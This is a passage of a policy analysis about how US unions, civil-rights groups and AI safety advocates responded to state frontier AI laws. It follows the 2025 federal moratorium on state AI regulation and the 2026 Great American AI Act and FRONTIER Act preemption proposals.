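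That spending probably did more than the bill to bring unions and safety advocates together. The Tech Oversight Project said that by December 2025 Leading the Future was spending millions against Bores. On June 12, 2026, after Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to a super PAC active in the race, the retail workers' union RWDSU (2026) called such donations "an assault on our democracy" and repeated its support for Bores against "the AI oligarchs". Bloomberg's donation is weaker evidence of an industry campaign, because Lasher had worked for Bloomberg when Bloomberg was mayor.

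Donors worried about AI catastrophe backed Bores for a different reason. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), by a writer who had recommended donating to him the previous October, described him as a likely champion in Congress for laws on "catastrophic and existential risk". A union member who resented billionaires could support him without sharing that concern.

CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected Lasher as the winner of the June 23 primary. Industry money may have contributed to Bores's defeat, but the race was crowded and had celebrity candidates, and Bores lacked the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the city's most successful progressive. *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026) reported that Mamdani stayed out of the race. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future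 for Democrats* (2026) reported that all three candidates he endorsed in competitive House primaries won that night. One of them, Claire Valdez, defeated Antonio Reynoso, whom District Council 37 and CWA had also endorsed. Union endorsements therefore failed in a second open seat, where the main division was between the party's left and its leadership. Bores's defeat is better evidence of the limits of those endorsements than of voters' views of RAISE.

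Later in 2026, Bores joined Scott Wiener and Daniel Didech, the legislator behind Illinois's frontier law, in asking AI companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. This request goes much further than the safety plans and incident reports that PEF had endorsed.

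## Why unions and civil-rights groups joined the fight against the 2025 moratorium

On May 22, 2025, three weeks before New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the US House voted to stop states from enforcing nearly all their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was part of a budget bill that passed 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Many unions and civil-rights groups that had taken no public position on the frontier bills came out against the moratorium.

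A frontier bill does little for a nurse whose shifts an algorithm assigns or for a job applicant whom software rejects. The moratorium would have blocked the laws that do help them, along with the frontier bills. Groups could also oppose the moratorium without agreeing on which state bills to support. In a June letter to the Senate, the Leadership Conference and more than 50 other organizations acknowledged that some of them were still debating many of those bills. EFF had opposed California's AB 2930 and Equal Rights Advocates had supported it, but both signed the letter, agreeing that California should be able to decide.

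### What the House text covered

The main clause of the moratorium in the U.S. House version of *H.R. 1* would have barred states and local governments until 2035 from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws during that time.

The moratorium's definitions made it very broad. An automated decision system was any computation based on AI, statistics or data analysis that produced something like a score or recommendation and significantly influenced or replaced a human decision. A simple statistical formula for ranking job applicants would have qualified. The state frontier bills apply to only a few developers, but the moratorium had no size threshold.

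One of the moratorium's two exceptions covered laws that helped companies deploy AI, for instance by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. To qualify, such a law also could not impose substantive requirements on AI unless federal law already did so, or unless the requirements came from a general law that treated AI the same way as comparable technology. The drafters joined these tests with "and", so a law had to pass all of them. Under a literal reading, an ordinary civil-rights statute would have failed because its main purpose is not to promote AI. A state could have argued that such a statute didn't "regulate" AI at all, but it might have had to win that argument in court.

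The second exception, which the House added late, was for provisions that carry a criminal penalty. In the AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, sent to the House around May 21, government affairs director Jody Calemine objected that this left states with only "a sledgehammer". For example, California could not have enforced the $500 civil penalty in its SB 7 for firing someone solely by algorithm, but it could have imposed a criminal penalty for the same act.

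The staff of Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, identified which existing laws were at risk. The table combines some of the examples in Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* with bills then before the California and New York legislatures.

| Kind of law | Example | Likely effect of the House text |
|---|---|---|
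| Frontier | RAISE Act, then a bill | No enforcement if it passed |
| Workplace | California's SB 7, then a bill | No enforcement if it passed |
| Discrimination | Colorado's AI Act | No enforcement |
| Government use of AI | New York's LOADinG Act | No enforcement for AI that the state buys from vendors |
| Consumer prices | San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software | No enforcement |
| Performers' likenesses | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Possibly no enforcement |
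| Sexual deepfakes | Washington's law on fabricated intimate images | Victims might lose the right to sue |

The moratorium would also have stopped seventeen states from enforcing rules that let consumers opt out of automated profiling. In New York, it threatened the LOADinG Act's job protections for state workers, which unions had won only about five months earlier.

The moratorium was less of a threat to SB 53 in May 2025, because Scott Wiener had not yet added the bill's transparency duties. The bill then contained a plan for a public computing cluster, which doesn't regulate anyone, and a whistleblower section, which a court might have treated as ordinary employment law.

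In a June 9 letter supporting the moratorium, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations noted that states and cities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. They argued that the strictest states would set the rules for everyone, because companies want to sell one product nationwide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported.

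This is a good argument for a national standard, but the House bill didn't contain one. According to News From The States, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1018, said that she would prefer federal rules but that states were acting because Congress wasn't.

### The tie to broadband money

The Senate had to change the text because a plain ban on enforcing state laws was unlikely to survive the chamber's budget rules. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a part of such a bill that has no real budget purpose, and overriding a successful objection normally takes 60 votes, as the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains.

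Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a funding condition. The June 5 version, described in Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband in underserved areas, and required states that wanted the money to pause their AI rules. Cruz's committee called the program "optional" and said that states which joined could still enforce technology-neutral laws on matters like consumer protection (Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*).

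Critics found a much larger threat in the wording. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and the new money came to only 1.2 percent of that. But the condition applied to funds under "this section", meaning the whole law that created BEAD, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, explained in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, used Utah as an example:

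1. The federal government had already committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would build the networks.
2. Even if Utah wanted none of the new $500 million, it would have to certify that it was not enforcing its AI laws.
3. If it refused, the Commerce Department could freeze or withdraw the $317 million.
4. The department could then offer the money back with the AI condition attached, or give it to a state that had accepted the condition.

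If the 50 states had split the new money evenly, Utah would have received $10 million, so the state could have risked losing about 32 times what it stood to gain.

The warning soon had an effect. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, had approved the text but told Cruz on June 26 to rewrite it. A new draft the next day fixed nearly all the problems the Center for American Progress had found, though the center still saw some risk to the older BEAD money. Cantwell was still warning on June 30 that states could lose all their BEAD funding, but the new draft had made that claim harder to justify.

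The broadband condition also brought internet-access groups into the opposition. The Benton Institute for Broadband & Society and the National Digital Inclusion Alliance signed the Leadership Conference's letter.

### The letters and the harms they named

On May 19, three days before the House vote, 141 organizations sent House leaders a letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, was listed first. The signers included SEIU, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the Leadership Conference, the Greenlining Institute and EPIC, as well as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

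Mozilla and the Distributed AI Research Institute signed a letter warning that unregulated AI could lead to "large-scale threats", such as AI helping people make biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure, although Mozilla and the institute's head of research had criticized SB 1047.

That warning takes up part of one sentence, which mentions rents and civil rights first. Most of the letter is about discrimination, chatbots that harm children, biased health care decisions and deepfakes. With 141 signers, few can have chosen the wording, so a signature is weak evidence that an organization worried about biological weapons, though it does show that the organization was willing to put its name to the warning. Nearly the same coalition repeated the sentence to the Senate on June 25, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), and added that no version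 of the moratorium was acceptable.

National unions sent the Senate a separate letter on June 18. The federation's press release, *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, lists the AFL-CIO and 29 other organizations as signatories. The letter (AFL-CIO, 2025) has 33 signatories: the federation, three of its departments and 29 unions. The press release omits Actors' Equity, the Communications Workers and the Iron Workers, who may have signed late.

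The unions described different dangers for different occupations. They said secret algorithms set nurses' schedules and patient assignments, and companies monitored warehouse workers even in bathrooms. They also said transport workers faced automation that could remove "the human in charge", and performers were losing control of their likenesses.

| Letter | Worker surveillance or automated firing | Discrimination | Algorithmic pricing or pay | Deepfakes | Biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure |
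|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress coalition, May 19 and June 25 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AFL-CIO to the House, May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| National unions to the Senate, June 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leadership Conference to the Senate, June | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The unions came closest to raising catastrophic risk when they remarked that nobody could easily predict, even a year ahead, what AI would be capable of or what new harms it would bring. Four unions that signed the June 18 letter (SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers and UFCW) had supported SB 1047, which suggests that they did not dismiss the subject. But the unions were asking senators to protect existing state laws, and no state had a frontier law in force that June. The RAISE Act had passed New York's legislature only six days before the letter.

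Unions also made a broader argument about power at work. Steffens and Sanders (2025), in *How Banning State Regulation of AI Harms Workers*, warned that employers could use algorithms to find the lowest pay each person would accept. They quoted a school bus driver who said managers read drivers' text messages during breaks through cameras installed to protect children. Most American workers have no union contract to limit such practices, so they depend on the law.

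Union members also stood to lose from the moratorium. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, told senators that the union had negotiated more than three dozen contracts covering AI. Schleuss (2025) compared these contracts to state laws because both are used to test ways of managing AI that others can copy.

### Why the AFL-CIO called the compromise worse

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. The deal cut the ban from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing some laws, including those on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars unauthorized imitations of a performer's voice.

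But the listed laws were safe only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In a letter to senators the next day, Calemine (2025) called the deal "dangerously worse than the original version in a big way", because the new test also applied to common law. Common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions, lets people sue for negligence, fraud or invasion of privacy even where no statute mentions AI.

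Suppose a hospital's software wrongly recommends sending a patient home, the patient dies, and the family sues the software company for negligence. Under the earlier Senate text, the suit could probably go ahead, because negligence law treats software like any other product. Under the compromise, the company could first argue that paying damages would be an undue burden on its AI system. Even if the company lost that argument, the family would have had to pay lawyers to fight it.

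Lawyers disagreed about how serious this was. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal as only naming some of the general laws that were already exempt. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, expected the new test to cause a lot of litigation. They thought it would probably defeat the exceptions Blackburn wanted, since the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies and so burdens them disproportionately. But they thought common law was unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, because it applies to everyone.

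That weakens Calemine's argument but doesn't refute it. The test was "undue *or* disproportionate", so a company could call a burden undue even if every other industry bore it too. Whether the compromise was worse overall depended on the law at stake. If the moratorium would block a workplace AI law either way, five years was clearly better than ten. But people in states with no AI laws had only general law to rely on, and the compromise could have taken away protection that the earlier text left alone.

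Opponents on the right agreed, and the conservative activist Mike Davis told Steve Bannon's audience that the compromise was "actually worse than the original", according to TechYes. Cantwell and Edward Markey of Massachusetts filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Their announcement quoted Davis and Bannon alongside the AFL-CIO, the ACLU, the dockworkers' union and parents' and children's groups (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*).

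Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, about a day after making it, and joined Cantwell's effort. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing it, and he was opposing every amendment on principle, according to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*.

### The defense bill and the executive order

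Republican leaders tried again on November 17, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were looking to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and asked for "one Federal Standard" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense and was "more galling" because so many groups had already objected.

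AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler wrote to the House on November 20 on behalf of 64 unions, calling it "outrageous" to reopen the question months after the 99 to 1 vote (AFL-CIO, 2025). She wrote about job cuts, discrimination and workers' rights, but not about catastrophic risk or SB 53, which California's labor federation had supported and Newsom had signed that September. Because unions had a frontier law to defend by then, this omission is better evidence of the AFL-CIO's priorities than the one in June.

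On November 26, more than 80 House Democrats opposed the defense bill proposal in a letter that called SB 53 a "common-sense framework". The signers included Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Ami Bera, who had all opposed SB 1047, and Luz Rivas, who had voted against it in the Assembly (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, but they had still changed their position, since they had earlier asked California to wait for Congress and now wanted Congress to leave the state's law in place.

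Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) published another labor letter on December 3, signed only by the AFT, the Transport Workers Union and Working Partnerships USA, a workers' group based in Silicon Valley. The signers warned of layoffs, algorithmic firing, wage manipulation, surveillance and unsafe driverless vehicles. The letter doesn't mention catastrophic risk, which ARI also works on. Unions probably hadn't lost interest, even though so few signed, since Shuler had written for the whole federation two weeks earlier.

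Congress passed the defense bill without preemption. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order in which he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. The House Democrats had objected to both measures in November, after reading reports of a draft order. They argued that a president should not use money that Congress had approved for broadband to punish states for an unrelated policy.

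The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal preemption law that would leave in place state laws on child safety and a few other subjects, such as states' own use of AI. It made no exception for laws on private workplaces or discrimination, and it criticized Colorado's discrimination law. Child-safety groups had won a concession from the administration that most workers and civil-rights groups had not.

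### How much these groups mattered

The moratorium had more support than the 99 to 1 vote to remove it suggests. A day earlier, it had seemed to have enough votes to pass. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, and an amendment fails on a tie, so if all 47 Democrats and independents voted to remove the moratorium, they still needed four Republicans. Four Republicans, including Blackburn, had opposed it from the start, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. While Blackburn supported the compromise, there were 50 votes for removal, one short.

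Blackburn's change of mind therefore mattered a great deal. IAPP's *A view from DC* concluded that a letter from 130 organizations about the "undue or disproportionate burden" test seemed to have prompted it. The Senate Commerce Committee described that coalition as working for children's online safety, consumer protection and responsible innovation. The May 19 signers had described themselves in similar terms, so unions and civil-rights groups may well have been among the 130. But Blackburn's own explanation cited other groups, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*.

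Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders on June 27 to drop the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators from both parties had already objected. These officials would have lost power under the moratorium, and senators knew many of them personally. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* gave conservatives most of the credit for the ban's defeat. Davis told AP he had texted Trump, urging him to stay neutral. Trump took no clear position on the ban that summer, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

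Advocacy groups, including some on the left, probably contributed most by examining the details. They spotted the threat to the older broadband money and the loophole in the compromise, and both gave Republicans reasons to object that had nothing to do with unions. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits the groups with bringing more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. However, ARI, the Center for American Progress and Cantwell's staff did much of the broadband work, and the AFL-CIO's letters were mostly about workers.

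Unions have more influence over Democrats than over Republicans, but Democrats were already united against the budget bill because of its cuts to Medicaid. Union opposition may have discouraged Democrats from helping Cruz, who was short of votes on the last night, but there is no sign that any were tempted. Unions had a better opportunity in the fall, with the defense bill. It needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats. A Democrat who might accept preemption in return for something else has to worry about the AFL-CIO more than Blackburn did.

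We can't tell from the final vote which of these influences mattered most, because almost every senator voted the same way. Dated private vote counts from Cruz's office would help. A drop in Republican support after the governors' letter of June 27, but not after the unions' letter of June 18, would suggest that the governors mattered more. Records of calls and meetings in Blackburn's office could show who first explained the burden test to her. Researchers could also check whether Republican senators turned against the moratorium earlier in states that had an AI law to protect, a governor who had signed the letter, or a large union membership.

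A narrower proposal would be the best test of the opposition, because it would satisfy some opponents and not others. If Congress exempted child-safety laws and most Republican objections disappeared, unions and civil-rights groups would have to stop the bill with Democratic votes alone. A proposal that overrode frontier laws but spared workplace and discrimination laws would instead test whether unions still objected. A House draft raised that question in 2026.

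## Whether unions would trade frontier laws for workplace laws

The 2025 moratorium threatened workplace, discrimination and frontier laws together, so unions' opposition to it didn't reveal whether they would give up one kind to keep the others. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a closer test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it for comment as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how employers, banks and landlords use those models. Unions rejected the draft even though labor would have kept most of what it had won in Sacramento and Albany.

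### What each side wanted before the draft

In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework in which Congress would preempt state laws that could "impose undue burdens" on companies, HR Dive reported. That wording resembled the "undue or disproportionate burden" test in the failed 2025 compromise. The White House also advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create new federal bodies to write AI rules.

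Labor set out its own demands that spring in a letter to Congress, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The institute, a progressive think tank, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The signers wanted a federal law with "a core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods" that would be "a floor, not a ceiling". They praised existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor-market data. They also asked the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, formed in December 2025, to give most weight to members who understood labor protections.

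The AFL-CIO, SEIU, the Communications Workers and the Leadership Conference signed the letter, as did two AI safety groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A third, the Future of Life Institute, added its name after the letter went to Congress. The letter is about what employers do with AI and doesn't mention catastrophic risk, so the safety groups were backing labor's agenda. That was new for Encode, which had not been on the support list for California's SB 7 the year before.

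The AFL-CIO had therefore ruled out a federal ceiling before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft. It objected to any law that stopped states from going further, whatever the subject.

### Where development ends and use begins

The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It exempted laws on the use or deployment of models. It would also have left general laws and common law in place, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Preserving those laws answered one of labor's main complaints about the 2025 compromise.

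The draft would not preempt California's SB 947, which requires a person to check a firing based mainly on software, because that law tells employers how to use a tool. But Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would preempt AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, a law on watermarking AI-generated content.

AB 1018, the failed California discrimination bill, shows how regulating the use of AI can overlap with regulating its development. Its 2025 version would have required employers to notify job applicants and hear their appeals, which regulates use. It would also have required software vendors to test their tools for bias before selling them, which looks more like regulating development. If California had passed that version, a court might have had to keep one part of the law and block the other.

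Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have owed similar duties to the US Commerce Department. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules, but the states could no longer have enforced their own versions or added to them. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The practical difference is that the frontier laws would have had a federal substitute, while AB 2013 would have had no comparable one.

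### The case for the bargain

In the Bloomberg Government opinion article *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." A law that both parties wrote would also be more likely to survive the next change of government.

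Their strongest selling point was the audits. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to hire an independent verification organization, an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would have checked whether the company was following its published safety plan and whether the plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The second check matters more, because a company can follow a bad plan. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described the audits as twice-yearly. IAPP saw them as a dramatic expansion of the audit requirement that the Illinois legislature had just passed. California and New York had dropped audits from their bills.

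The draft was stronger than SB 53 in other ways too. Its fines ran up to $1 million a day, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 53, it protected contractors who blew the whistle, and it entitled employees who faced retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. But according to Trahan's office, it protected only people who reported violations of federal AI law, whereas SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious danger that breaks no law. The draft's 15-day deadline for most incident reports matched California's and was much longer than the 72 hours in New York's final RAISE Act.

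The sponsors offered workers mostly information. If AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the employer would have had to say so in the 60-day notice that federal law already requires, and estimate the share of job losses due to AI. The Labor Department would have published forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and studied how to help displaced workers. Obernolte and Trahan argued that Congress needed these facts before it could write good policy.

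Finally, the preemption would have expired after three years, an end date that Trahan's office attached only to the preemption section. If the rest of the law stayed in force, states could have started adding to a federal minimum in 2029 or 2030. This was a far better offer than the 2025 moratorium.

### "Hard no"

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), and Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They called the bill "a giveaway to the AI industry" at workers' expense and said they were echoing the AFL-CIO's statement. They objected that it would block responsible state laws and leave power with a few billionaires who had shown they couldn't be trusted. Their short statement doesn't cover the audits or the line between development and use.

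*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI also dominated much of the AFL-CIO's national convention that June. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, told Axios that elected officials had shown "a dearth of leadership" on putting workers first. She told Semafor that unions would try to shape state and local AI laws (*AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*). A three-year limit on what states could do would have come just as unions were planning to ask states to do more.

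On June 18, a coalition of more than 130 organizations raised the most detailed objections in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signers included AFSCME, AFT, the Communications Workers, SEIU and the Writers Guild of America West, as well as Economic Security California Action and TechEquity. The AFL-CIO did not sign, but several of its largest affiliates did.

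The coalition argued that development and use cannot be separated in practice. If a state forbids an AI model from helping a user build a biological weapon, the company complies largely by training the model to refuse. It would also rely largely on training to comply with a law that forbids a lending model from discriminating by race. A company could therefore describe almost any rule about a model's behavior as a rule about its development.

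The coalition had some evidence that companies would describe rules on deployment as rules on development. When California considered AB 1064, a deployment bill to keep systems with certain risks away from children, critics said that complying would force developers to change how they trained and evaluated their models.

That argument is strong but slightly overstated. Developers can also filter a model's output, restrict who may use it or withdraw it from a state. A court might well decide that a ban on a harmful result doesn't "specifically" regulate development, even if retraining is the easiest way to comply. California's AB 1836, one of the coalition's examples, mainly covers people who make or distribute replicas of dead performers, so it seems fairly safe from preemption. Laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky are better examples. They let a self-driving car operate only if its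 system can obey traffic laws and stop safely when it fails. This is a condition on using the car, but the manufacturer has to meet it when designing the software.

The coalition worried more about the cost of fighting these cases than about losing them. Its signers wrote, "Preemption does not have to win in court to win." A state attorney general with a small budget might decide not to sue a very rich company if the case would begin with years of argument over what "development" means.

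### Why sparing workplace laws was not enough

Distrust of the exceptions explains much of the refusal, and it is the explanation best supported by the coalition's letter. Unions had reason to worry even though SB 947 looked safe. An early version of SB 7 had put duties on software vendors too, and under the draft, a state that tried to restore those duties could have ended up in court.

The draft did not spare everything that unions wanted, either. SAG-AFTRA had backed AB 412, a California bill on disclosing copyrighted training material. The bill closely resembles AB 2013, one of the laws the draft would have preempted. Writers, voice actors and musicians have a clear interest in such laws, and groups representing all three signed the coalition's letter. A nurse who wanted limits on scheduling software could accept the line between development and use much more easily than a voice actor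 who wanted to know whether a company had trained on her recordings.

Fear of precedent is almost as prominent in the letter. The signers called the draft the next step in an industry campaign that had already failed twice in 2025. If Congress accepted a narrow ban in 2026, companies could ask for a longer or wider one in 2029. An end date reduces this risk, but Congress often extends temporary laws. By 2029, companies would also have spent three years organizing their business around the ban.

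The lack of worker protections mattered too. Weingarten and Nelson complained that the bill put corporate interests above workers' rights. The coalition called the workforce training "worth doing" but said Congress could pass it separately. Neither document mentions the layoff notices, which would have been the main new duty on employers but would not have helped the delivery driver whose bonus depends on a faulty camera. The draft mostly proposed to study workers, although the spring letter had asked Congress to put them at the center of the law.

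Of the possible reasons for the unions' opposition, solidarity with safety advocates has the least support in their own statements. The coalition mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks, and objected that even with audits the draft wouldn't require any company to "keep a dangerous product off the market". The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocate, signed, but Encode and ARI did not, and Weingarten and Nelson didn't mention catastrophic risk. ARI fought the draft separately. It ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call.

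Unions and safety advocates thus wanted the same outcome, but mostly for different reasons. The refusal is weak evidence that unions would sacrifice their own goals to protect SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The draft offered them little in return, since it only let states keep workplace laws they already had. A real trade would have given workers something new, such as a national ban on firing people solely by algorithm, in exchange for a single federal law on frontier models.

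### The narrower bill of July 2026

The sponsors kept the part of the draft on frontier models and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The bill was a better test of whether unions would defend frontier laws for their own sake. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a preemption clause limited to disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is meant to displace.

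| State law or bill | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier duties in California, New York and Illinois | Replaced, with preemption for three years | Replaced, with no end date |
| Summaries of training data (AB 2013) | Blocked | Probably survives |
| Vendors' bias tests (AB 1018, 2025 version) | In doubt | Probably survive |
| Human check on firings (SB 947) | Survives | Survives |
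| Laws protecting minors from AI | Survive if they regulate use | Expressly protected |

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) still leaves room for lawsuits. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, so a state could argue that a law already in force isn't new, although the sponsors clearly intended to displace such laws. The bill also lets states apply civil-rights law to companies that use AI, provided the states put no obligations on developers about training or evaluation. A vendor might cite that condition to challenge a state's bias test. The vendor's case would be weak, because the bill's main clause covers only catastrophic risk and AI safety incidents, but the state could still have to pay to defend its law.

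The July bill did much more for people worried about catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, noted that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. Auditors would have continuously assessed the safety measures of the largest developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and reported at least every six months. The commerce secretary could have suspended the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals, and a company that defied an order could have owed $10 million a day. The power to suspend models addressed the coalition's complaint that nothing in the draft would keep a dangerous product off the market.

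The FRONTIER Act did less for workers than the June proposal. It dropped the layoff notices, the forecasts, the study of aid for displaced workers and the whistleblower protections. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that employees had no way to report violations of the new rules, and it still opposed the limits on states. The sponsors also removed the three-year end date from the preemption clause, which suggests that unions were right not to put much faith in it. But the new clause was much narrower than the one in June.

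Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, admitted that the bill was "not perfect" but wanted one that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The industry group TechNet welcomed the bill without fully endorsing it.

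National unions do not seem to have responded to the FRONTIER Act with anything like "Hard no". Perhaps they cared less once their own workplace laws were safer, which would mean that some of them could accept losing the state frontier laws. But they also had little reason to campaign, because the bill had not come to a vote that would have forced them to take a position. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that House leaders referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, with no further action by early September.

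### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, and that strong AI legislation was now much more likely.

Even with those numbers, Democrats could not pass a law alone. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, 11 and 29 more than they would have. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw the veto as a reason for Congress to choose light rules. Trump has repeatedly asked for preemption, so it is the obvious demand for Republicans to make in exchange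 for their votes.

On December 1, Trahan (2026) announced in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that she was updating the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced in July, to make it tougher. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government order a company to fix specific problems or pause a model if the company failed to control catastrophic risk. She argued that the July bill's requirements had been the most Democrats could hope for under a Republican Congress and were now only a starting point. She also said the laws in California, New York and Illinois had provided a blueprint, although her July bill would have displaced much of them.

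Unions now have less reason to accept a federal ceiling on state laws than they did in June. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in force, subject to the administration's lawsuits and funding threats. The House Democratic commission that labor appealed to in the spring can't pass a bill, but Democrats will soon decide which bills get hearings.

Some of the groups' public terms are stricter than others. The AFL-CIO and the other signers of the spring letter would accept a federal law that set a minimum for worker protection and let states go further. The June coalition wants the audits and enforcement by state attorneys general enacted now, without preemption. It said Congress shouldn't displace state laws until it was ready to offer "far stronger protections" on every subject it took over. In 2025 many of the same groups had told senators that no version of the moratorium was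 acceptable. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested a less demanding condition to Roll Call, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

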